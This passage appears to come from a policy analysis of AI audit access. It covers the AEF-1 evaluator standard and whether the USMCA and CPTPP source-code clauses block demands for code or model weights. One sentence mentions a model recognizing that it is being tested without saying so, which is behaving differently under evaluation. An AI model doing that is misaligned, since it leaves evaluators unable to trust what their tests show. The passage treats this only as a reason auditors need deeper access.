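AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. The access needed therefore depends on the claim under test. An evaluator checking whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests might need only queries and a version without filters. One who wants to report that a model never recognizes a test without saying so would need its activations. AEF-1 can't force a developer to provide them, but if the developer refuses, an evaluator who follows the standard can decline the work or narrow the claim.

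### Trade agreements and source code

Some trade agreements bar governments from forcing foreign companies to reveal their source code. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, prohibits a member from requiring access to source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using software owned by a person or company from another member country. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, contains a similar ban.

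Neither clause blocks most of the demands described above. The USMCA doesn't prevent California from requiring access from OpenAI, because OpenAI is an American company. The EU is not a party to either agreement. Canada would have to consider the USMCA if it made access to OpenAI's code a condition of selling ChatGPT there. The CPTPP wouldn't normally protect code owned by an American company, because the United States is not a member.

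The USMCA's exception lets a regulator or court require a company to hand over source code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, with safeguards against disclosure. A regulator investigating an incident would easily qualify. A rule that every model must pass a code review before sale would be harder to defend, although a government could argue that each review was a specific examination.

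The CPTPP has no such exception for investigations. Its ban covers only mass-market software, though, and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. The agreement also allows contracts that provide for source code, and lets governments require changes to code to comply with the law. Whether an online chatbot counts as "mass-market software" is arguable, since its users never receive a copy.

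Neither agreement defines source code, so lawyers could dispute whether it includes weights. A developer would argue that weights determine a model's behaviour, so disclosing them reveals as much as disclosing a conventional program's code. But source code ordinarily means instructions that people write, whereas weights come from training. The USMCA also protects algorithms, but this gives developers little help because it covers only algorithms expressed in source code. The Commission's regulation lists source code and model weights separately, which suggests that its drafters saw them as different, but a trade panel wouldn't have to follow that usage.

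On the ordinary meaning of "source code", these clauses restrict outside-the-box access more than white-box access. A model's training code is plainly source code, as is much of the software in its safety filters. A developer can let an auditor read activations or fine-tune the model through an interface without revealing any of that code.
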